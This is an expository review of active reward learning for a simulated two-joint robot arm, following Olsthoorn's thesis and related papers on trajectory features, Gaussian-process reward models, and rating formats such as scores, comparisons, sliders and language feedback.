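# Teaching a robot a task from human ratings when it is not told the goal or its timing

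## What the robot is told and what it must learn

Active reward learning is a way of teaching a robot a task by grading its attempts. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a number for how well it did, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. Usually an engineer writes the formula that produces the number. In active reward learning, a person rates a few of the attempts, and a statistical model fitted to those ratings supplies the numbers for the rest. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and tested it on a simulated arm and a real robot hand. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) added a new rule for choosing which attempts to rate. *Segmented active reward learning* (Olsthoorn, 2017), a master's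 thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied the method to a harder setting, in which the robot starts without the facts that define its task.

The thesis uses a simulated arm with two joints that moves in two dimensions. The arm's hand (the "end effector") starts at a known position and must finish at another known position, passing through a particular point at a particular moment on the way. The person giving the ratings knows the point and the moment, but the robot is told neither.

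A rollout is one execution of the motion, and it produces a trajectory, the record of the motion over time. Olsthoorn writes a trajectory τ as an ordered list of states, commands and time stamps. For this arm, only the hand's position at each time step matters. The policy is the adjustable rule that produces the motion, here a set of numbers, θ, that shape the hand's path. During learning, the algorithm adds different random noise to θ for each rollout, so a single policy produces slightly different paths to compare.

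The return, R(τ), is a single number that measures how good a whole trajectory was, and a reward function is the formula used to calculate it. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assigns a reward to every time step and adds the rewards up, often giving later steps less weight. Olsthoorn does not discount later steps, and individual steps play little part in his setting because the person grades only a whole motion or, in one variant, a stretch of it. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

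### Why not write the reward by hand

A simple reward formula for the two-joint arm penalizes the distance by which the hand misses its target point. Olsthoorn opens with an example of what can go wrong. An arm trained on such a reward passes precisely through the point but takes a long, needless detour to get there, because the reward does not depend on the length of the path. The engineer can add a penalty on distance travelled, but must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter path. To test a weighting, the engineer has to train the robot with it, look at the result, adjust the weighting and train again, which takes a lot of time in practice.

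Grasping gives a less tidy example, since there even the first term of the formula is in doubt. Researchers have designed many measures of grasp stability. Yet, as Daniel and colleagues remark on the strength of earlier studies, the grasps that result from these measures do worse than grasps learned from kinesthetic teaching, in which a person takes hold of the robot and moves it through the motion. The journal article of 2015 adds that even non-experts can indicate a good grasp. This is second-hand evidence from one kind of task, but it fits the general complaint in both papers: a hand-written reward only moves the demand for expertise. Someone who no longer has to design the controller must instead know the task well enough to write down what success is, and that can be just as hard. (The group's own hand-written reward for grasping, a target for total fingertip force, led to grasps that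 lifted the box but did not keep its orientation.)

An older approach is to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from example motions a reward function under which those motions would be the best choice. Whoever provides the examples must be good both at the task and at performing it on the robot. Daniel and colleagues give throwing a basketball as a skill that is hard to demonstrate. Rating takes less skill, since a person who could never guide the arm along a good path may still recognise one. Olsthoorn adds that demonstrations contain only behaviour to copy, whereas a low rating on a failed attempt marks behaviour to avoid.

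### How ratings become a reward

A person cannot sensibly rate every rollout. Each of Olsthoorn's experiments takes up to 250 rollouts, which is few for the field. The ratings are therefore used to fit a reward model, a function that predicts the return of unrated trajectories. Olsthoorn and the Darmstadt group both use a Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

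A model can't learn from full trajectories with only a few dozen ratings, because each trajectory is far too long an input. The designer therefore first reduces the trajectory to features, which are numbers computed from it, such as the average position of the hand. If φ(τ) is the list of features, the model fits a relation R(τ) ≈ f(φ(τ)). Daniel and colleagues call the feature values outcomes and explicitly assume that the reward depends only on them. This is a strong assumption, because two motions with the same features get the same predicted return, however different they look to the person rating them.

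The robot carries out a batch of new rollouts, five in the thesis, each with its own noise on the policy parameters. A formula called an acquisition function scores how useful a rating of each rollout would be. If the highest score clears a preset threshold, the algorithm makes a query, which is a request for the expert to rate that rollout. The algorithm adds the rating to its data, refits the reward model and scores the candidates again, repeating this until no score clears the threshold. In some rounds, no score clears it at the start, so the algorithm makes no queries. The reward model then predicts a return for every rollout in the batch, rated or not, and the policy moves towards the parameters that produced the high predictions. The robot uses the improved policy to generate the next batch.

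Daniel and colleagues argue that collecting all the ratings before training the robot would not work, because the early rollouts are bad. A reward model fitted only to bad motions cannot guide the policy to a good one, and there are no better motions to rate until the policy improves. The reward model and the policy must therefore be learned together. Olsthoorn describes this as one optimisation inside another. The inner one searches for the policy that does best under the current reward function, and the outer one adjusts the reward function so that the resulting motions earn high ratings.

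### The via-point and the via-plane

To check whether the loop has learned the right thing, an experimenter needs tasks with a known answer. Olsthoorn uses two. In the via-point task, the one described above, the hand must travel from start to end and cross the point xᵥ at time tᵥ. With x(t) for the position of the hand at time t, the true return is

R(τ) = −‖x(tᵥ) − xᵥ‖

that is, minus the straight-line distance between hand and point at the set moment. A perfect motion scores zero. A hand that is two centimetres away at that moment scores −0.02, with distances in metres. Only that one moment counts, so a hand that crosses the exact point a second late still loses marks for wherever it was at tᵥ. (Olsthoorn elsewhere calls this return quadratic, but the formula he prints is the plain distance.)

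In the via-plane task the hand must keep to a plane for a set interval instead of crossing a point at an instant. For an arm that moves in two dimensions the plane shows up as a line. If xₚ is the position of the plane and I the interval, the true return is

R(τ) = −Σ (x(t) − xₚ)², summed over all time steps t in I

Squaring the deviations gives large ones disproportionate weight, and summing them penalizes a lasting deviation more than a brief one. Olsthoorn suggests that combinations of points and planes can describe practical movements, such as steering around an area with obstacles or approaching a target from a set angle to insert a part.

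In his harder experiments, the hand must both cross a via-point partway through the motion and follow a via-plane at the end. The true return is then a weighted sum of the two formulas. Suppose the hand misses the point by two centimetres and later runs five millimetres off the plane for a hundred time steps. Without weights, the first error would lower the return by 0.02 and the second by 100 × 0.005², or 0.0025. Correcting the first would therefore raise the return eight times as much as correcting the second, only because of the units and the number of time steps.

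The robot never receives these formulas. Olsthoorn adds random noise to them to create a programmed expert, which stands in for a human rater over many repeated trials. Olsthoorn also uses the formulas without noise to evaluate the finished motion.

The via-point formula has no term for path length, so the precise but roundabout motion in the opening illustration would score zero, the best possible score. A programmed expert that uses this formula can therefore show whether the algorithm finds a hidden point and a hidden moment, but not whether ratings correct the detour, which was part of the motivation. A human rater could give the detour a lower rating, but that would help only if the features captured the difference.

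### What Olsthoorn withholds and what he supplies

Olsthoorn aims to teach these tasks "purely on expert feedback". The strength of that claim depends on what is set up before the first rating.

| Item | Status | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the via-point or via-plane | Withheld | Only through ratings |
| Moment of crossing, or interval on the plane | Withheld | Only through ratings |
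| Relative weight of the two objectives | Withheld | Only through the size of the ratings |
| Start and end of the motion | Supplied | Preset in the motion controller |
| Duration | Supplied | The same for every trajectory |
| Position of the hand over time | Supplied | Measured in each rollout |
| Features | Supplied | Chosen by the designer |
| Type of motion controller | Supplied | Chosen by the designer |

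The supplied motion controller is a dynamic movement primitive, a standard generator of smooth paths. Its adjustable parameters bend the path, while a built-in pull brings it to a preset end position, so the robot never has to learn from the ratings where to stop. The pull also affects what the robot learns. In the via-point experiments, the arm learned to approach the point from above, which Olsthoorn attributes to the end position being below the point.

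Every trajectory has the same duration, so a moment learned from one rollout carries over to the next. In an eight-second motion, "three seconds in" and "three-eighths of the way through" are the same instant. If the robot could also choose how fast to perform the task, the two could be different instants, and the robot would have to learn from the expert's ratings which one mattered.

The algorithm outputs a desired path for the hand in x and y coordinates. A separate part of the simulation converts that path into joint movements, follows it somewhat imperfectly, and returns the path the hand actually took. The algorithm treats this process as a black box, so it does not need to learn how the arm's joints move the hand. The reward model can use the actual path, including its deviations from the desired one.

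Of the information the robot is given, the features reveal the most about the task. Olsthoorn excludes any feature that contains a task parameter, such as the squared distance to the via-point, and instead uses the hand's average position in separate time segments. These features keep the goal hidden, but a designer who supplies them has already decided that the task depends on the hand's position rather than its speed or the force it exerts.

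The usual description of the method omits that the robot is also given tuned algorithm settings. Before the rating experiments, Olsthoorn used a programmed return function to tune the policy-learning algorithm, including the amount of random noise. These settings do not contain the position of the via-point, and an experimenter has to choose them somehow. But a person teaching a robot a new task would have no programmed return function to tune with, so "purely" is a slight overstatement here.

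The expert knows the point and the moment, and the robot can recover them, but the expert may never have put a number on the third withheld item, the relative weight of the objectives. When the expert gives one grade for a motion with two objectives, that grade reflects how the expert weighs them. When the expert grades segments separately, the weighting depends on the scales, so if one objective gets marks up to a hundred and the other up to five, learning will concentrate on the first. Olsthoorn concedes in his conclusions that reward learning replaces the problem of tuning weights in a program with a problem in assigning ratings.

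### Where the assumption comes from

Olsthoorn presents withholding the goal and its timing as a correction of earlier work. He writes that the reward model in the 2015 article's via-point experiment had the exact position of the point and the time slot for crossing it, information that is usually missing in practice. He describes the model's input as the difference between the position of the hand and the via-point. A model with that input only has to learn that a smaller difference is better, and how steeply the ratings fall as the difference grows.

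The published texts neither confirm nor contradict him. The 2015 article contains two short experiments that it plainly labels as via-point tasks. One is a comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, and the other is a trial with a different policy-learning algorithm. The article does not state the features for either experiment. The 2014 paper describes the same two experiments in nearly the same words and also omits the features.

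There is indirect support for this. Both papers assume that suitable features are known in advance, and their first example is the minimal distance to goal positions. The 2015 article also lets the policy depend on the context, which is the part of the initial situation needed to describe the task, and its examples include desired target locations. Either the features or the context could therefore supply the goal before anyone rates anything. The results also fit this reading. With a single via-point, Daniel and colleagues report a score of 995, apparently out of 1,000, after only five ratings. That would be surprisingly quick for a model that had to learn both a place and a time from scratch. This is an inference from the numbers, though, and Olsthoorn may simply have known more about the experiment than the article records.

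It is also not quite clear which experiment Olsthoorn means when he says that he adopts the task of the article's first experiment. In that experiment, a simulated arm with five joints reaches for a target. Daniel and colleagues call this a reaching task in the text, but they title one chart of its results "Five Link Via Point Task". If Olsthoorn means this experiment, his account of the input is wrong. Daniel and colleagues deliberately made the task harder by supplying features based on the joints instead of the position of the hand. The reward model received five numbers, which included neither the target nor the distance to it, and had to learn from the ratings which postures brought the hand close. The target did appear in the programmed expert's formula, 1,000 minus 100 times the distance, but Olsthoorn's programmed expert contains the via-point in the same way.

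His criticism about timing holds up better, even here. Five numbers for five joints describe a single posture, so the designers must have chosen the moment that mattered when they built the features. The papers do not state this, but it is hard to interpret a five-dimensional input any other way.

The other experiments differ in how much the reward model was told about the goal. For grasping, it received only the magnitudes of the fingertip forces, with no information about the object or which forces make a good grasp. In the 2015 article's pendulum task, where a motor must swing a hanging pole upright, the features already contained the goal. The simulated version had a single feature, minus the summed distance of the pole from upright. The programmed expert used that same quantity, plus noise, as its rating, so the model had to learn little more than that the rating equals the feature.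 On the real pendulum, the group added a second feature for the pole's energy, and the model had to learn the desired value from the ratings. The group considered this value difficult to set by hand.

Earlier work had therefore already addressed part of the problem Olsthoorn set out to solve. Its models had learned from ratings which postures or which forces were good, without a target to measure against. But no experiment whose features are on record also required the model to learn when during a motion the hand needed to be in the right place.

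## Choosing trajectory features that do not reveal the goal

How much a robot has to learn from ratings depends on the features its designer computes from each trajectory. If those features already contain the goal's location and timing, the ratings add little. Otherwise, the robot has to learn both from the ratings.

The whole trajectory is far too long to use as the reward model's input, although using it would avoid having to choose features. If the robot recorded the hand's x and y coordinates ten times a second, an eight-second motion would produce 160 numbers. With only a few dozen ratings, almost every new motion would differ from the rated ones in many of those numbers, and the ratings would provide little evidence about which differences mattered to the person.

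For a five-joint arm, Daniel and colleagues compared the usual method, which predicts the reward from five features, with one that predicts it directly from the 100 parameters of the motion controller. The direct method had not found a good solution after 50 ratings, and beyond that point the version with features did significantly better. This agrees with what one would expect, but it isn't a clean test of the number of inputs, because the direct method also used a different procedure to search for better motions.

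### Features that contain the answer

For the via-point task, the most helpful feature is the distance between the hand and the point at the set moment:

d(τ) = ‖x(tᵥ) − xᵥ‖

Supplying d(τ) as a feature reveals the goal and its timing, because computing it requires xᵥ and tᵥ. It also makes the learning problem easy. The true return is −d(τ), so the reward model only has to learn a straight line in one variable, and a handful of ratings is enough.

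A feature can also reveal the place of the goal without its time, or the time without the place. To compute the minimal distance to a goal position, which Daniel and colleagues give as a typical example, the designer must know where the goal is but not when the robot should reach it, since the minimum can occur anywhere in the motion. For a via-point with a fixed time, this feature would also mislead, because a late crossing still gives a minimal distance of zero. The position of the hand at tᵥ reveals the time but not the place. The mean position of the hand over the whole motion reveals neither, and a designer can compute it without knowing about the via-point.

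A mean position also needs a more flexible model. Olsthoorn describes features as "candidate reward functions", which fits d(τ) well because a smaller distance is always better. The description fits a mean position badly, because the return has to rise until the mean reaches some unknown value and then fall. Many reward-learning methods use a weighted sum of features, which can only rise or fall steadily as a raw coordinate increases, so it cannot produce this peak. A Gaussian process can, so Olsthoorn's choice of features depends on his choice of model.

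Hiding the goal also makes the reward model harder to reuse when the via-point moves. A model fitted to d(τ) can be reused by entering the new coordinates and time, but a model fitted to mean positions has learned one particular location, so the old ratings no longer apply.

### Equal time segments

A mean over the whole motion loses nearly all information about timing. A hand that visits a point early can have the same mean as one that visits it late. Olsthoorn therefore cuts each trajectory into segments and computes the features separately for each. He assumes that nothing is known in advance about which moments matter, so he divides each eight-second motion into four equal segments.

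For a segment with n time steps, the features for the x coordinate are the mean and, optionally, the variance:

m = (1/n) Σ x(t)

v = (1/n) Σ (x(t) − m)²

The y coordinate is handled the same way. Four segments with two means each give eight inputs, and adding the variances makes sixteen. In the basic version, a single Gaussian process takes all the inputs. In the variant where the person grades each segment separately, each segment has its own Gaussian process with two inputs, or four with the variances.

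With segments, the model can learn when the task happens by learning which inputs matter. Suppose the ratings vary with the mean position between two and four seconds but not with the other means. Once the model has learned to discount the other means, it has in effect located the task in the second segment, though only to within two seconds.

### What a mean and a variance can distinguish

Suppose the via-point lies at x = 0.40 m and the hand must be there at 2.5 seconds, which falls in the segment from two to four seconds. This example ignores the y coordinate. One path stays at x = 0.40 m throughout the segment, another rises evenly from 0.20 m to 0.60 m, and a third falls evenly from 0.60 m to 0.20 m. The last column of the table shows what happens if the via-point lies at x = 0.30 m instead.

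| Path from 2 to 4 s | Mean (m) | Variance (m²) | Position at 2.5 s (m) | Miss, point at 0.40 m | Miss, point at 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rising | 0.40 | 0.0133 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.40 | 0.0133 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With means alone, the constant path and the rising path give the reward model the same input, although one hits the point and the other misses by ten centimetres. If a perfectly accurate rater gives them 0 and −0.10, the model can only treat the difference as noise and will predict something near the average for both. Further ratings of such paths would only reduce the model's uncertainty about that average.

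The variance separates these two paths, but not the rising path from the falling one. With the point at 0.40 m, this happens to be harmless because both paths miss it by the same amount. With the point at 0.30 m, the rising path passes exactly through it and the falling path misses it by 20 cm, yet their features are the same.

Reordering the positions within a segment does not change their mean or variance. A reward model that relies on these features therefore cannot express anything that depends on the order of events within a segment, such as the direction of travel, the exact moment of a crossing, or whether the hand swept past once or went back and forth. The features also treat x and y separately, so a hand that moves right and up gets the same four numbers as one that covers the same ranges moving right and down. Covariance, which measures how x and y vary together, would distinguish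 these two movements, but the features do not include it.

The robot can often solve the via-point task anyway. If the mean is at the point, say 0.30 m, and both variances are close to zero, the hand stays near the point for the whole segment, including at the right moment. But the model cannot rank a quick, well-timed pass above a badly timed one. A robot trained this way will tend to linger around the point even if the person doesn't want it to.

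Olsthoorn found a similar limit with the arm that approached the via-point from above. He notes that it is hard to build a reward model that favors a more elegant approach from below when the inputs contain only average positions. "The expert cannot resolve this problem," he writes. A climbing path and a descending path through the same point can have the same average positions, so a person may rate the climbing path higher for a reason the inputs don't capture.

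His rating window shows the person the mean position in each segment as well as the path, because the reward model relies on those means. Ratings based on the means are easier for the model to fit. But a person who relies on them is judging whether the hand was near the point on average, not whether it crossed the point on time.

For the via-plane, the two features fit almost perfectly. Suppose the plane runs parallel to one of the axes, so that only one coordinate counts, and the hand has to follow it for exactly one segment. The sum of squared deviations in the true return can then be rewritten:

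Σ (x(t) − xₚ)² = n[(m − xₚ)² + v]

The true return is thus an exact function of the mean and the variance, and the robot only has to learn xₚ from the ratings. Both conditions appear to hold in Olsthoorn's tests, where the interval is the last of the four segments and he describes a good path there as flat. Without the variance, a hand that wobbles around the plane looks as good as one that follows it.

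### More segments or fewer ratings

Shorter segments would recover some of the lost timing. When the hand moves at a steady speed, the mean of a segment equals the position at its midpoint. The mean is furthest from the actual position at either end of the segment, where the difference is the speed times half the segment's duration. At the rising path's speed of 0.2 metres per second, this difference is 20 centimetres for two-second segments and 10 centimetres for one-second segments. To reduce it to 2 centimetres, the designer would need segments of a fifth of a second. An eight-second motion would then have forty segments, which would require eighty inputs for the means alone.

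Each additional input reduces how much the model can learn from the same number of ratings. Two motions that agree in everything relevant may still differ in many irrelevant inputs, and until the model has learned to ignore those, a rating of one motion reveals little about the other. A quadratic with all its cross terms has 45 coefficients for eight inputs and 153 for sixteen. A Gaussian process does not fit a fixed list of coefficients, but these counts give an idea of how quickly the possibilities multiply. Olsthoorn similarly explains that his single Gaussian process with sixteen inputs learned the reward less well because it had twice as many inputs to sort into relevant and irrelevant. The number of ratings needed probably grows more slowly than the number of coefficients, because the motion controller produces smooth paths, so the means of neighbouring short segments would rise and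 fall together.

The designer also has to decide how to use the inputs. Eight one-second segments with only means need sixteen inputs, the same as four segments with variances. They would separate all three paths in the example. The means for the third and fourth seconds are 0.40 and 0.40 for the constant path, 0.30 and 0.50 for the rising path, and 0.50 and 0.30 for the falling path. Finer segments therefore seem the better choice for a via-point, while the variance is better for a plane that fills a whole segment. Olsthoorn used four segments in all his experiments, so his results do not show which compromise is best.

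Olsthoorn's tests also don't show what happens when the task does not line up with the segments, because the plane occupies exactly one segment and the point lies inside another. If the hand had to follow the plane from five to seven seconds, the interval would cover half of the third segment and half of the fourth. Each mean would then mix one second that counts with one that doesn't. A designer who knows nothing about the timing should expect this to happen often.

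Like the thesis, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) divides motions in time. Its robots carry objects in households and at a shop checkout, and learn from a person who picks or makes a slightly better trajectory than the one proposed. The method splits each trajectory into three parts because different parts can have different requirements. For instance, a robot putting an object down may have to move closer to obstacles and be more careful. For the arm, the features in each part include the highest and lowest wrist and elbow coordinates, where Olsthoorn uses means. Like the means, these extremes would not distinguish the rising path from the falling one. To capture oscillation, the method adds features from a spectrogram, which records how much of a movement is slow and how much is fast. A mug that bobs up and down can have the same average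 height as one that travels smoothly, but the two have different spectrograms.

That list has 75 numbers per trajectory, compared with Olsthoorn's sixteen. The method can probably handle that many because its model is a weighted sum with one weight per feature, and each correction adjusts every weight whose feature differs between the two trajectories. But a weighted sum of raw coordinates cannot be used to find an unknown location. The features in each part include the object's minimum distance from the goal location, so the designers supplied the goal here.

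### Joint angles and fingertip forces

Hand positions are not the only features that leave the goal open. The joint angles in the reaching task of Daniel and colleagues do so too, but the ratings then have to teach the model the arm's geometry as well. For an arm that moves in a plane, with link lengths l₁ to l₅ and joint angles q₁ to q₅, the position of the hand follows from the geometry:

x = Σ lₖ cos(q₁ + … + qₖ)

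y = Σ lₖ sin(q₁ + … + qₖ)

Learning the combined effect of these formulas and the target is harder than finding a single peak, because an arm can often reach the same point with its elbow bent to either side. The average of those two postures is a straight arm whose hand overshoots. With five joints and only two coordinates to match, the arm has whole families of good postures. But the policy changes gradually, so the model only needs to be accurate near the postures the robot currently produces.

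The geometry of the arm is a fact about the robot and is the same for every task. An engineer can program it once, so that the robot needs to learn only what is specific to the task from the ratings. Olsthoorn does this by computing his features from hand positions. The reaching task shows that a Gaussian process can work with joint angles, but that is no reason to prefer them when hand positions are available.

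Grasping is different because no engineer has a formula to program. Even so, the fingertip forces seem to have contained enough information. The reward model fitted to ratings led to grasps that kept the box's orientation, while a reward that Daniel and colleagues wrote by hand using the same forces did not. They remark that such behaviour is hard to encode by hand from forces alone. The person could recognise a good result, and fitting the model to the ratings captured how that result related to the forces.

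### Is the choice of features task knowledge?

One can object that a designer who picks the features has already described much of the task. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) states that the chosen features "dramatically impact the reward functions that can be learned altogether".

Olsthoorn's procedure gives some support to the objection. He began with only the means, found that the arm followed the plane poorly, and concluded that the average position did not give enough information for a via-plane task. He then added the variances to reward a flat path. This change was sensible, but he could choose it only because he knew that the task involved a plane. Someone who knew only that the ratings had stopped improving could just as easily have added speeds or more segments.

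In 2014, Daniel and colleagues left the problem of finding good features outside the scope of their paper and assumed the features were known, "as is usually assumed when designing reward functions". In their 2015 article, they added that their model estimates the importance of each feature from the data, so simple features can be enough for complicated tasks.

Their appeal to usual practice is fair when the comparison is with hand-written rewards. An engineer who writes a reward also needs features and must then decide how to combine them, which the method learns from ratings instead. But hand-written rewards usually include distances to a known goal among their features, and a method that is supposed to find the goal from ratings cannot use those. The fact that other methods make the same assumption does not justify Olsthoorn's claim to teach tasks "purely on expert feedback".

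Estimating importance from data helps more, since a designer can include features without knowing whether they matter. Olsthoorn does this by supplying all four segments and having the model estimate which are relevant. However, while a model can learn to ignore a feature, it cannot recover a distinction that none of the features contains, such as the one between the rising and the falling path. A designer could guard against such gaps with a very long list of features, but the model would then need more ratings.

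The objection shows that "purely" is too strong, but it does not refute the more modest claim that the features hide the goal. A practical test is whether a designer could change the task without changing the features. The distance to a particular point at a particular moment fails this test because it suits only one task. Olsthoorn's eight means worked both for the via-point alone and for the point and plane combined, although less well for the plane, and they would work for any other via-point to within the resolution of the segments. They limit the search to hand positions over time, and the ratings determine one place and one segment.

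Another option is to let the system learn some of the features too. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) combines hand-coded features with features that a neural network learns from a person's choices, on the grounds that the learned features can capture qualities of a trajectory that the designer missed.

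## Collecting ratings from a human expert

The robot has to learn from the expert whatever it can't learn about the goal from the features. The expert can give one motion a numerical score or say which of two is better, and can judge a whole motion or only part of it. These choices affect how many questions the robot has to ask and how reliable the answers are.

### A number or a comparison

Many earlier methods inferred the reward by asking a person to compare the robot's attempts, typically the latest one with the best so far. Daniel and colleagues asked for numerical ratings instead, partly because the answer to a two-way comparison conveys at most one bit of information. It conveys less when the answer is predictable, and almost nothing when the latest attempt is obviously worse than the best one.

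The precision of a rating depends on the person as well as the scale. Psychologists use the term channel capacity for the amount of information a person can transmit about a stimulus, which limits how many levels of it they can tell apart. Daniel and colleagues cite a 1956 review in which George Miller put this capacity at 1.6 to 3.9 bits, or about three to fifteen levels, for stimuli that vary in one dimension, such as the pitch of a tone. In the group's grasping experiment, the expert could give any rating within ±1000. Whole numbers alone offer 2,001 options, or about eleven bits, but by Miller's figures most of that precision would be meaningless. The group also cites a 1951 experiment by Hake and Garner, in which people did better when rating on a scale than when choosing from fixed categories. The difference wasn't significant, so the experiment is only weak support for using a continuous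 scale instead of, for example, ten grades.

By a rough calculation, ranking twenty motions from best to worst takes about 61 bits, and therefore at least 62 comparisons. Twenty ratings of three bits each would provide about as much information. This estimate favors ratings, because Miller's figures come from people identifying simple stimuli, and the quality of a motion is not so simple. Still, a person answering every question by hand would notice even half that saving.

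Raters can also use numbers to show how strongly they prefer one motion to another. Comparisons with the best motion so far don't distinguish a slightly worse motion from a much worse one. Olsthoorn did the rating himself in his human trials. When a rollout happened to follow the target very closely, he could rate it far above all earlier ones, which created what he calls a "spike" in the reward model and led the policy to a very accurate motion. This took some luck, since the algorithm does not choose which motions to have rated by how good they look.

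The main argument against numerical ratings is that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, which Daniel and colleagues concede. To give a motion six out of ten, a person has to remember what a six meant for earlier motions, while comparing two motions doesn't require this. Daniel and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found considerable noise in people's ratings of actions. They include this noise in their reward model, which works for random errors but not for standards that drift during a session.

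The two formats are similar in practice. Olsthoorn's rater can use any scale, because the policy update depends only on the relative differences between rollouts. He therefore has to place each new motion correctly among those he has already rated, which amounts to comparing it with all of them at once. To do this, he must remember the earlier motions or have them in front of him.

### How much better, and in which direction

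Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, kept the two motions but replaced the choice with a slider. At one end the person strongly prefers motion P, at the other motion Q, and the middle means no preference. In their model, a person without any noise sets the slider to

ψ = [R(P) − R(Q)] / (αδ), limited to the range from −1 to 1

where δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available motions, and α is the fraction of it at which the person pushes the slider all the way. An ordinary choice reveals only the sign of R(P) − R(Q), whereas the slider also reveals its size.

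In a driving simulation with ten features, the group measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 questions, using the best of three ways of selecting questions, the score was 0.86 with the slider, compared with 0.77 when the choices were "P", "Q" and "about equal". The slider raised the score by similar amounts with the other two ways of selecting questions.

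The results with people were more mixed. Groups of 18 and 14 participants taught a robot how to serve a drink, answering ten questions with a slider and ten with a three-way choice. Models trained on the slider answers predicted participants' answers to further questions significantly better, but participants did not rate the resulting motion significantly higher. They found the three-way choice easier, and they did not find the slider more expressive, although expressiveness was the reason for introducing it.

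One explanation is noise. The slider had 21 positions, in steps of 0.1. After pilot trials, the group assumed errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, or three and a half steps, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then limits each answer to

½ log₂(1 + 1/0.35²) ≈ 1.6 bits

however well the robot chooses its questions. If the true answers are spread evenly along the slider, the limit is just under one bit. The same noise would also blur a three-way choice, so the slider keeps its advantage, but a much smaller one than 21 positions suggest. Wilde and colleagues themselves suspect that their model of the user is inaccurate, in which case some of this "noise" is a poor fit rather than carelessness.

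Their reward model is a weighted sum of features, so it could not find an unknown via-point from hand positions. The slider does not depend on that model, because each answer is a noisy measurement of the difference between two returns, and a Gaussian process can learn from both differences and single values.

Ratings and sliders don't show what the robot should do differently. Suppose the hand's mean x position in the relevant segment is 0.30 m, and the grade corresponds to a miss of 0.10 m. The target could be at 0.20 m or 0.40 m, and in two dimensions it could be anywhere on a circle around the hand. The robot needs more ratings to find the direction, whereas a person could give it by saying "further right".

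In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) train a reward model from such remarks. They first train neural networks on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ, so that a sentence corresponds to a shift in the networks' internal representation of a trajectory. A person then watches one motion and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove", and the networks use the remark to produce an imaginary improved motion. The researchers train the reward model to score this motion above the one the person saw, and above the motions that other remarks would have produced. The second comparison relies on the assumption that people mention whatever change would help most.

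Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, once with language feedback and once with ordinary comparisons, for 20 questions each. Averaged over the survey questions, the language method scored 23.9% higher. It also took 11.3% less time per question, even with the typing. Nine of the ten people found the language method time-efficient, and one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient, against six for language. Yang and colleagues did not test numerical ratings. A rating, like language feedback, requires watching only one motion, so language might not save any time over ratings.

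Using this kind of feedback for a hidden via-point would take a lot of preparation. The group collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences for this one kitchen task, and the sentences covered speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon. A remark such as "get there a second earlier" would need training examples about timing. Feedback can also become so specific that it is an instruction. A person who types "be at 0.40 m after 2.5 seconds" has told the robot the goal. That may be sensible, but the robot then no longer has to infer anything from ratings.

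### Rating a whole motion or one segment

A grade for a whole motion does not show when the motion went wrong. If a motion gets three out of ten, the fault could lie in any of its four segments, and training the reward model to identify which one takes many more grades.

In Olsthoorn's other variant, the person grades one segment at a time, so each grade applies to a roughly known time. In his trial with a single via-point, the models for the three irrelevant segments all settled at zero and only the model for the second segment had a peak to learn, so the rater had in effect told the robot which two-second segment mattered.

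Olsthoorn favors grading segments because the grades are more specific and the person has less to judge at a time. For the second reason, he cites Miller's limit and argues that people make errors when they have to judge too many motions. But Miller's limit concerns how finely a person can distinguish stimuli, not how many they can judge before tiring, and the thesis does not measure rater overload. Olsthoorn's own experience is better support. With two objectives and one grade per motion, he had to track how each rollout did on both and combine that into a single number. Grading segments removed this difficulty because the two objectives, the point and the plane, lay in different segments.

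The table shows how many ratings the expert gave in each human trial. In each sum, the first number is how many ratings were used to set up the reward model, and the second is how many he gave during learning.

| Task | Whole motions | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Via-point | 8 + 17 = 25 | 32 + 10 = 42 |
| Via-point and via-plane | 8 + 33 = 41 | 32 + 6 = 38 |
| The same, with variances as features | 8 + 29 = 37 | 32 + 27 = 59 |

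Each entry comes from one trial, so small differences mean little. However, the method itself requires eight initial ratings for each of the four segment models, and in the via-point task 24 of those 32 ratings went to segments that turned out not to matter. Each rating should take less effort, since a segment is only a quarter of a motion. But the rater must also keep the segments' rating scales in proportion, because the scales determine how much each objective counts.

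Some goals get lost altogether when a person grades segments. Olsthoorn's method adds up the predicted rewards of the segments, so it can only represent goals that split into separate parts. Suppose the hand should stay at the same height in the second and third segments, but either of two heights, low (L) or high (H), will do. With f and g as the rewards for the two segments, the matching motions should score higher than the mismatched ones. But

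[f(L) + g(L)] + [f(H) + g(H)] = [f(L) + g(H)] + [f(H) + g(L)]

so the matching pair and the mismatched pair always have the same average, whatever grades the person gives. A single model that takes all the segments as input does not have this restriction.

Even when a goal splits into parts, a person may misjudge one part without seeing the rest. In the pendulum task of Daniel and colleagues, the motor is too weak to lift the pole directly and must first swing it the wrong way to build up momentum. A rater who saw only that first swing could easily give it a low rating.

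### What the rater sees

In Daniel and colleagues' simulated reaching task, a human expert set each rating on a vertical bar in a graphical interface. In their general procedure, the robot repeats the motion to be rated so that the expert can watch it first.

Olsthoorn's rater looks at three graphs in a window instead of watching a robot. The graphs show the hand's x position over time, its y position over time, and its path in the plane. The window also marks the via-point, displays the mean position in each segment, and shows the rollouts he has already rated as annotations in the background.

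The method assumes an expert who knows the task, so the rater may see a target that the robot doesn't know. But a marker on a graph also lets him read off how far the curve passes from the target at the right moment. Someone watching a real arm would have to judge when 2.5 seconds have passed and where in empty space the point lies. If the hand moves at 0.2 metres per second, misjudging the moment by a quarter of a second shifts its apparent position by five centimetres. Ratings made from the graph are therefore likely to be more accurate than ratings of a physical robot.

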